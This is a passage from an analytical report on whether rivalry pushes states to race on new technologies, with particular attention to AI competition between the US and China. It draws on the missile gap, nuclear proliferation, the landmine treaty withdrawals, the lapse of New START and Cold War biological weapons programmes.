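| **Joint estimate, September 1961** | September 1961 | 10–25 |

Even the last figure was too high. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the Soviets had deployed their first missile model at a single site with four launchers. The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union by 1961, and probably by 1959.

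Poor evidence caused much of the error. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of missiles did not mean a lack of missiles. The military services' budget interests also influenced the estimates. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the largest exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from an inflated threat, the Air Force, which wanted money for missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave much lower figures. In September 1961 the Air Force still dissented from the new estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

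Politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower used leaked estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Soviet claims also encouraged belief in the gap. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had organised mass production of the missiles. He wanted the political benefits of a large force before he had one, and Americans who wanted a bigger military budget had a motive to believe him.

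The false belief had large effects in the United States. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the government started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic weapons at once. It is harder to show that these programmes provoked the Soviet build-up. By mid-1964 American analysts expected the Soviets to have 205 to 235 launchers. But they had concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred and had decided in about 1958 to wait for a less cumbersome missile. The Soviets might have built them even if nobody in Washington had spoken of a gap. The episode is therefore good evidence that interested parties can inflate a threat and that governments will act on it, but weaker evidence that the inflated threat becomes real.

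### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China is competing with the United States to develop and sell AI. The critics claim only that it is not trying to be first to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. In a later chapter titled "The most dangerous fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote the passage and broadly agree. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they see little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest a race to superintelligence. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

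Chinese government plans support doubts that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, and its most urgent purpose is to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something for which the country will "explore development paths". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that Transformer found no concerted government attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project to build AGI would require.

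Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap ending in superintelligence. Transformer replies that these companies spend far less than American ones, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The comparison is unfair because Zhipu is a small company, whereas Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

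The overall difference is still large. Abiri reports that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, and that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. The investment figures leave out state money, which matters more in China, but the computing figure includes both state-funded and privately funded equipment.

A shortage of chips could also explain China's caution. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to put everything into computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think that a system must learn by acting in the physical world. American chip controls may provoke Chinese leaders for no benefit if they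 are holding back because they do not believe in AGI, but if they are holding back because they lack chips, the controls may be preventing the race that the critics say does not exist. The available evidence does not show which reason matters more.

Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, and the state wants a strong AI industry that does not depend on American suppliers, but there is no public sign of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

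### How Chinese commentators read the slowdown

The heads of American AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026 to reduce the pressure to race, but commentators in the *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, treated the request as another move in the race. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved, and added, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them a decisive lead.

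Qi gave some evidence for this reading. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and a leader whose advantage is shrinking gains if everyone stops. Given the accompanying request for tighter chip controls, a Chinese official with ordinary suspicions could think that the United States wanted China to slow down more than it wanted to slow down itself.

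These commentators, too, have a purpose in treating every American proposal as containment, because China then never has to consider whether to slow down and its companies can carry on. The foreign ministry was more guarded. In the statement that warned against "fear-mongering", its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also called for open and inclusive development, but he did not announce a race to superintelligence or offer to slow down.

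Another trade researcher, Zhou Mi, said that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. The American critics similarly accuse Washington of projecting its own hopes and fears about AGI onto China. Zhou's colleagues may be making the same mistake about the United States when they assume that American warnings about safety can only be a competitive tactic.

### The realist reply

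Realists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power, can accept that the race story began as a sales pitch and still think that governments must plan for a race, because even a false belief about a rival has real effects. If Chinese officials have concluded that the United States means to contain them, they will prepare for that, and American politicians cannot undo the preparations by changing their language. Chip controls and data centres would remain, and a promise of restraint would be unconvincing because a government can make one without giving anything up. This is a good answer to the view that better language alone would end the rivalry. It also gives governments a strong reason not to spread false beliefs about their rivals.

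The other part of the reply is that capabilities matter more than declared aims. A government can change its aims in a week, while engineers, chip factories and power stations take years to acquire. A country that develops AI to run its factories gains much of what it would need to pursue superintelligence later. An American planner who relied on the wording of the AI+ Initiative could be badly unprepared if Chinese leaders changed their aims.

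The missile gap is a reason for caution about this argument, because analysts who judge a rival by what it could do still have to guess what it will choose to do. American analysts were broadly right that the Soviets could build many missiles, and they thought such a force would be valuable to Moscow, so they predicted a large and steady build-up. Soviet leaders chose to wait, and as a result the estimate of February 1960 was at least 35 times the four launchers the Soviets had deployed.

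They also have to decide which capabilities to count. The best Chinese models are close to the best American ones, which suggests a tight race, but the United States had ten times the computing power, according to 2025 figures. Computing power is probably the better guide for a crash programme to reach superintelligence, because that would need a great deal of it in one place. If Beijing began taking chips from its companies and concentrating them in a single project, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than any speech by an American executive.

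## Whether insecure states adopt new technologies sooner

Realists and their critics disagree about how states respond to rivals, and history offers a more direct test than argument. If rivalry pushes states towards deployment, countries should have adopted new technologies faster in more competitive periods. The largest study of the subject finds that they did. However, it defines a competitive period as one in which power was evenly spread among states, which can happen without weak agreements or an acute threat of war.

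### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tracked how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies between 1820 and 2008. The technologies include ships, railways, telegrams, tractors, electricity, mobile phones and the internet, and most have military as well as civilian uses. They calculated the annual growth in each technology's use per person in each country. They dropped a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a country replacing telegrams with telephones would not be counted as falling behind.

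Their measure of power starts from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The average of the six shares is the state's share of power, *π*. With *n* states, the concentration of power is

√[(Σ*π*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

This measure is 0 when all states are equally strong and 1 when one state has everything. With four states, shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent give 0.2, and shares of 55, 15, 15 and 15 per cent give 0.4. The actual figure has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

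Milner and Solstad expect states to adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more evenly among them, because of how governments respond to lobbying. New technologies usually harm somebody, and the people who stand to lose lobby the government to block them. The government can give in when falling behind other states is safe. In the formal model, a dispute turns into a conflict only if the two sides are close enough in strength for each to have a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise the weaker side backs down. If rivals' strengths range evenly over 10 units, and a country will fight only a rival within 1 unit of its own strength, one rival in five is close enough to fight. If the range shrinks to 5 units, two in five are. A modest technical improvement then matters in more disputes, so the government has more reason to overrule the lobbies.

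The main statistical test uses 82,567 observations and controls for each country's political system, its recent wars and civil wars, and its distance from places that already used the technology. At the average concentration of about 0.28, use of a technology grew by 4.26 per cent a year. At 0.24, one standard deviation lower, it grew by 5.6 per cent. The number of telephones per person doubles in about 17 years at the slower rate and about 13 years at the faster rate. No other influence in the main comparison, including civil war and the type of government, made as much difference.

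When Milner and Solstad averaged all countries and technologies into one figure a year, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the world's pace of adoption. Two slow-moving trends can match by coincidence, so they examined which changed first. Past changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. New technology is therefore less likely to have caused the shifts in power, although a third factor could have driven both. The effect seems to build slowly. A version of the test in their online appendix, which allows for the previous year's pace of adoption, implies that a fall in concentration from 0.28 to 0.24 adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in the first year, but about 1.4 points if it lasts.

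Sweden's railways illustrate the argument. For more than 25 years, members of the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state funding, and private attempts to build railways had failed. Opponents argued, among other things, that railways might spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the parliament that met the next month soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Members had long known that trains could move troops, but defence had become more urgent. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways. The government clearly overrode domestic opposition for the sake of security. But the war among the great powers explains the decision at least as well as the spread of power among states, which had changed by only a third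 of a standard deviation since 1845.

### Even power, danger and haste

Milner and Solstad treat an even spread of power as a sign of fierce competition, and they find more wars and military disputes in years when power was less concentrated. This may be partly because the number of states has grown, and more states can have more disputes. In the appendix, they use the share of states that entered a dispute instead of the number of disputes, and concentration then accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation.

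The evidence that danger speeds up adoption is mixed. Use of a technology grew about 1.2 percentage points faster when there were twice as many disputes worldwide. But adoption was about 1.8 points slower during the Cold War than at other times with the same concentration of power, despite the danger of nuclear war. Countries that had been at war the year before adopted technologies little or no faster than others. Even a large rise in military spending by neighbours and great powers added only a few tenths of a point. Adoption followed the worldwide balance of power more closely than threats close to home. The study did not measure the strength of treaties, so it cannot show what happens when agreements weaken.

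The result is also less certain than it would normally be with 82,567 observations, because concentration has the same value for every country in a given year. The data therefore contain fewer than 200 yearly values of concentration, and those for neighbouring years are similar. Anything else that changed across the world at the same time could explain part of the pattern. Allowing for the spread of democracy, for example, cuts the estimated effect in the yearly figures by more than a third.

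If states adopt technologies to defend themselves, the effect should be stronger for technologies with military uses. Milner and Solstad found that the estimated effect grew by about 20 per cent when they left out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use. But it grew by nearly 40 per cent when they left out transport other than railways, such as lorries, ships and aircraft, which are useful in war. Military usefulness may therefore be only part of the explanation.

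Fast adoption is also not necessarily reckless. Most countries in the study were taking up inventions that already worked elsewhere. Milner and Solstad count "prohibitive safety standards" among the barriers governments use to keep technologies out. A government that dropped such a standard would appear in the data as a faster adopter, whether the rule had protected passengers or only shielded canal owners from competition. They also found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies. Their results therefore concern deployment and provide little evidence on whether rivalry makes states develop an untried technology sooner.

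### Threats and invention

In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues that "creative insecurity" drives national success in science and technology. In his account, new technology redistributes wealth and power within a country, so the losers use politics to slow it down. Governments overcome this resistance when they fear foreign enemies more than unrest at home, because they then need industries that can make weapons, or exports that can pay for imported ones.

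In a talk titled *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018), Taylor listed twenty long-standing democracies, from India to Norway, that had not become top competitors in science and technology. Good institutions were therefore not enough. Taylor then scored countries from 1 to 5 on the balance between domestic tensions and external threats, and compared the scores with patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors cited often. Innovation was generally faster where external threats dominated. The countries that rose fastest were Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had reason to worry about larger or hostile neighbours.

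However, the score also reflects conditions other than threat. A country scores higher if it has few strikes, little economic inequality and no recent civil war, and each of these could help inventors even in a country with no enemies. Sweden, Switzerland and Canada were also among Taylor's most innovative countries, although none faced dangers like Israel's or Taiwan's.

Brummer (2022), in *Innovation and Threats*, measured threat more directly, by adding up the power of states that could threaten a country and whose foreign policies differed from its own. Countries that faced greater threats innovated more, and tended to do so at the frontier of defence technology. This is better evidence that danger encourages development as well as adoption. But neither Taylor nor Brummer measured how carefully people tested their inventions, and a count of inventions leaves out the ones a government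 decided not to pursue.

### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint, because many countries could have built them and the military gain was obvious. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to the bomb into three stages and found that countries were more likely to advance if they faced external threats, lacked a great power's protection, or had weak ties to the world economy. Their level of economic development also mattered.

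These conditions do not reliably predict which countries will build nuclear weapons. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered important. It checked whether each variable still had an effect when others were included, and whether it helped predict cases left out of the analysis. Only a minority explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions.

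One reason for this is that countries rarely build the bomb. Suppose an ordinary country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of building it in a given year, and a severe threat raises that to 1 in 100. Threat would be an important cause, but anyone who predicted that a threatened country would build the bomb that year would be wrong 99 times out of 100. The measures are also crude. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, point out that a threat affects policy only through leaders' judgements and domestic politics. They think the political strength of groups that want an open economy matters more than most of the variables Bell tested, because these groups have much to lose from isolation.

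Officials at the time also expected far more countries to build the bomb. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more might have it by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. By then only China and Israel had it. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. The other four never built nuclear weapons, and only nine countries have them today.

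Threatened states had several reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, credits alliances with much of this restraint. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its own allies. Export controls made the materials harder to get, while sanctions and the danger of attack made a secret programme riskier. Robichaud thinks the most important cause may have been a growing belief that respectable states do not acquire nuclear weapons. The effect of that belief is hard to separate from the other causes, because the countries that accepted it often had an ally's protection too.

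Cost was another reason for secure states not to build nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, who said in 1974 that if his country were satisfied with its conventional defences, it would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. Pakistan was not satisfied with them and went on to build the bomb. The book also quotes a Brazilian navy minister who thought that building one would be stupid because "We have no threats."

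A severe threat can also prevent a state from getting the bomb, because a weak state with a powerful enemy is the most likely to be attacked before it finishes building one. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) therefore recorded the threat a country faced, its strength relative to its enemies, and the protection it had from allies.

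Taiwan and South Korea show that insecurity can affect two technologies differently. Both were among Taylor's fastest-rising innovators, and both began work towards nuclear weapons but stopped under American pressure. They depended for their defence on the United States, which welcomed their electronics industries but opposed their nuclear weapons work. An ally with that much influence can hold back a threatened state, but no outside power has comparable influence over the United States or China.

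Researchers also disagree about whether civilian nuclear technology leads to weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that civilian programmes also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects can operate at once. Civilian trade in dual-use technology can therefore support restraint if suppliers can withdraw something the buyer needs.

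### Technologies that states gave up

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of restraint, but there may be many others. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) lists technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The Soviet Union stopped work on an early computer network, and some biological weapons programmes were slow or had little success.

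Those who think rivalry rules out restraint can reply that many of these abandoned projects were bad ideas. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and long-range missiles could do the same job. The American military put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon worked better, and no target required Teller's bomb. Governments that drop such projects give up little, so these cases do not show that they would forgo a decisive weapon.

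Maas accepts that governments dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Others ended because of political instability or quarrels between institutions, and Maas thinks moral concerns, treaties or public pressure played a real part in only a few cases. But Maas also warns of a bias towards assuming that a technology would never have worked once a government has abandoned it.

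Sweden's nuclear programme is a stronger case than most on the list. Sweden had the scientists and industry to build a bomb, lay close to the Soviet Union and belonged to no alliance, but it gave up the idea in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces and partly because of opposition at home. But Swedish planners had some reason to expect American help in a war, so the country was less exposed than its formal neutrality suggested.

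AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter standard, looking for cases in which people gave up something valuable because of harm to others. The group had investigated only three by 2023: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The group estimated that such trials could have been worth more than a trillion dollars during the COVID-19 pandemic. These cases show that societies can resist large economic incentives, but none of them involved a risk that restraint would give a military rival the advantage.

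A fair count would have to separate restraint from technical failure. Dall'Agnol (2024), in *Defence Economics and Innovation*, treats threat, technical feasibility and domestic politics as separate influences on large defence projects. Maas writes that restraint was easier when a technology took many years to develop without producing profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI, which earns money at every stage and has many developers.

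### The landmine treaty

States that have agreed to hold back can reverse that decision. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, although for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using these mines.

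In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia, which has used these mines extensively in Ukraine. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028.

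In terms of the two games, these countries had been holding back alone, because Russia had never accepted the ban. This was tolerable while an invasion seemed unlikely, but the value of holding back alone, *S*, fell after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's decision mainly to a reassessment of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war. Political changes in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's population and economy.

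The withdrawals are strong evidence that an acute threat can end restraint even in democracies that had kept a treaty for years. But the threat was not sufficient by itself. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, five announced their withdrawal and Norway stayed in the treaty. The five also took about three years after the invasion to announce their withdrawals, and Finland's new mines are still years away.

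The treaty's withdrawal rules are meant to keep members in during a war, but they also give a threatened state a reason to leave before one starts. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, already at war, instead said it had "suspended" the treaty, which Canada and the United Nations say it has no right to do.

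Landmines are an old, cheap weapon whose effects armies know well, so the withdrawals are better evidence of states abandoning restraint than of states rushing an untested technology into use. The harm falls largely on civilians. Mines and other explosives left by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

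### The end of New START

The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, is a test of what happens when an agreement lapses. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

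In their last full exchange of figures, in September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia declared 1,549. It is difficult to know what either side has deployed since, because neither now has to report its numbers or admit inspectors. Both have missiles that can carry more warheads than they did under the treaty, so they could deploy more warheads without building new missiles.

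Preparations are easier to see, and American politicians were preparing for the end of the treaty's limits before they expired. To meet those limits, the United States had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert tubes on these submarines so they could carry more missiles, and barred the government from committing the money before March 2026.

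This fits the idea that weak agreements favour deployment, but New START's lapse was not the only change. American supporters of a larger force also point to China's growing arsenal, which the treaty never covered. If the United States adds warheads, it may be responding to a shift in power that would have strained the treaty anyway. Lavrov's statement shows that restraint can outlast the legal duty, at least as a declared policy. Such a policy is fragile because, without inspections, each side has to guess whether the other is keeping to it.

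### Agreements that followed crises

Danger can also lead to agreements. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following June they agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the crisis gave both leaders a stronger reason to conclude one.

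The agreements did not limit most of the arms race. The treaty permitted underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before. France and China refused to sign it. The Soviet Union built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1970. The crisis made the superpowers more careful about fallout and communication, but it also gave Soviet leaders reason to conclude that they needed a larger force.

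Later shocks strengthened the controls on nuclear technology. Robichaud describes how India's 1974 test led exporting countries to coordinate their rules. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War led to wider powers for international inspectors in countries that agreed to those powers. In both cases the established nuclear powers were limiting what others could acquire, which is easier than agreeing to limit themselves.

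These events frightened governments for a different reason than the invasion of Ukraine did. Washington and Moscow learned from the Cuban crisis that nuclear war could ruin both of them, which raised *C*, the harm they expected from a catastrophe. Russia's neighbours learned from Ukraine how badly they might fare without mines, which lowered *S*. An AI accident that visibly endangered several countries might also raise *C*, whereas a successful attack by one country with AI weapons would be more likely to lower *S*.

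### Data that would settle the question

To test whether insecure states adopt new technologies sooner, researchers would need to follow a large set of technologies from the first proposal onwards, including some that nobody built. For each technology, they would record when each state could have started work, when it had a working version and when it deployed that version. They could draw the set from old military research plans to avoid choosing only famous weapons or famous cases of restraint.

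Researchers would also have to measure the three kinds of instability separately, recording for each year which agreements were in force and when they were due to end, how power was shifting, and whether leaders expected war. Private government papers would be better evidence of those expectations than military budgets. Comparing similar countries would help too. For example, Finland and Norway both border Russia and belong to NATO, but only Finland left the landmine treaty.

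The most important missing information is how long states tested a technology before using it, which safety rules they waived, and how many accidents followed per unit in use. If insecure states deploy sooner without a higher accident rate, they are probably cutting delays caused by lobbying or bureaucracy, but if the rate also rises, they are probably giving up safety for speed.

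## Evidence from genetic engineering

Genetic engineering changes an organism's DNA, and the same laboratory methods can help make a vaccine, a hardier wheat plant, a child with an altered gene or a deadlier germ. Nearly all governments have renounced biological weapons, and most of those with a policy on gene-edited children forbid creating them, but many have loosened their rules on gene-edited crops. Because the technique is much the same in each case, comparing these policies helps show what makes restraint last.

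### States that gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or natural poisons to harm people, animals or plants. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024) cites a study of the unclassified evidence, which found that 44 countries had been suspected of pursuing them since 1915. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably had one, three only considered it, and 18 probably never had one. Nearly half the suspicions were therefore probably wrong or exaggerated, which is worrying if suspicion can give a rival a reason to start its own programme.

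Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that most biological weapons programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread germs over large areas, and only Japan has used them on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. The number of programmes running at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after an international ban took effect.

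The number of countries thought to have offensive biological weapons programmes is much lower now. In April 2025 the US State Department accused Russia and North Korea of having such programmes and raised concerns about Iran and China. It described North Korea's programme as "dedicated, national-level", according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

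### Opposite decisions in Washington and Moscow

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The government destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the laboratories to other work. Nixon gave the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" as a reason. According to Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, he also acted because he thought the weapons had little use on the battlefield and were an unreliable deterrent, and because he hoped that renouncing them would soften criticism of American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

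Nixon gave up germ weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States could hold back alone because it lost little by doing so (a high *S* in the two games). It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Cross and Carus note that Britain and France also gave up germ weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet government opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) reports that the two superpowers dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

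At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, most of which it carried out after the treaty was in place. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Several factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year if the country expected a major war.

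Weak agreements are a poor explanation for the Soviet decision, because relations with the United States were improving and the two governments also signed nuclear arms treaties in May 1972. An acute threat of war is a more likely explanation, but that threat came from China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the known Soviet delivery systems could reach China and Europe but no part of the American mainland except Alaska.

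In the most detailed account, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) places much of the responsibility on people inside the Soviet system. He writes that Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist with access to the Politburo, wanted the state to pay for modern biotechnology and promoted it as a weapon. Colleagues credited him with saying that the party would never fund ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal.

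Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. The political leaders left most military decisions to the general staff, so little could stop an enthusiastic general backed by a famous scientist. This account relies heavily on interviews with scientists from the civilian side of the programme, who were not present when the leaders made their decisions. Government documents from the time remain secret.

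The American programme had begun in a similar way. Cross and Carus write that scientific advisers saw germs as a promising new form of warfare, and that poorly sourced reports of German work did more to justify the programme than to cause it. Allied intelligence overestimated Germany's programme and almost entirely missed Japan's.

### What each side believed about the other

Soviet officials had reason to doubt Nixon's announcement, partly because of American disinformation. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-1971.

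The extent of the harm done by the false messages is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and senior scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the ban. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention it, but these papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

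Zilinskas gives Soviet distrust more weight. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former American weapons site in August 1972 and complained that the visit had been superficial. Weapons scientists had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that they had to do the same. Yet Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had enough raw information to know that the American programme had ended.

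The belief in a secret American programme was probably useful to people who already wanted a larger Soviet one. It kept scientists at work and made it easier to overrule opponents in the general staff. In this respect the case supports the critics who say that interested parties inflate threats. It goes further than the missile gap did, because a false story about a rival helped an illegal weapons programme continue for about twenty years.

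Washington made the opposite mistake and greatly underestimated the Soviet effort. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The underestimate made American restraint easier in the 1970s and 1980s. But when a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and revealed much of the programme, the United States did not rebuild its own and pressed Moscow to stop. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to end it, though three military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders.

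Secrecy also made the Soviet programme more dangerous to Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk. It killed about seventy people, according to *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024). The authorities blamed tainted meat, because an honest warning would have exposed a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Soviet biological weapons programme got its funding because of genetic engineering, but the technology added little to its arsenal. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 germ agents and the means to deliver them. According to Leitenberg, its stocks still consisted of bacteria and viruses that had not been genetically modified, despite a great effort to develop engineered weapons.

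### Whether new biology will start another race

Cross and Carus consider a new biological arms race "highly unlikely", mainly because germs are poor weapons. Armies have hardly ever used them, and the few attempts achieved little. Cross and Carus also think states use arms races to match or deter each other, which requires each side to know roughly what the other has. Governments could count battleships and can watch nuclear tests, but they cannot compare hidden germ programmes. A government that wanted to deter an enemy with germ weapons would have to announce them, and so admit breaking the treaty that bans them.

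Cross and Carus also test whether false alarms lead to a race. For about a decade, Russia has accused the United States and others of running secret biological weapons laboratories. If fear alone drove states to build such weapons, some of those that believed the accusations should have started programmes, but Cross and Carus know of none that has. They also dispute the claim that artificial intelligence will make the weapons easy to develop, because somebody still has to grow, test and spread a real organism, which takes money, practice and an organisation.

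The evidence for this is weaker than their confidence suggests. They say that intelligence agencies can hardly detect a small covert programme, so the number of known programmes may be historically low partly because the agencies have missed some. In 1980 a careful analyst could have written a similarly reassuring article about the Soviet Union, which had a covert programme at the time.

Biberman argues that genetic engineering removes the faults that made germs unattractive as weapons. New "genetic weapons" could take countless forms, so defenders would not know what to prepare for. An attack might look like a natural outbreak, and even a victim who recognised it might never learn who was responsible, so threats of retaliation would deter nobody. Biberman also cites signs of official interest, including Vladimir Putin's prediction in 2012 that weapons based on genetics and other new principles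 would surpass nuclear ones, and a 2020 Chinese military textbook that treats biotechnology as a new area of national security.

Patrick and Barton take a middle position. They accept that Nixon's judgement may have been right in 1969, but think AI could help governments design germs that are more virulent and more precisely targeted, perhaps at an ethnic group or even one person. Given the mistrust between the United States and China, they can easily imagine each country arming itself because it fears what the other is building.

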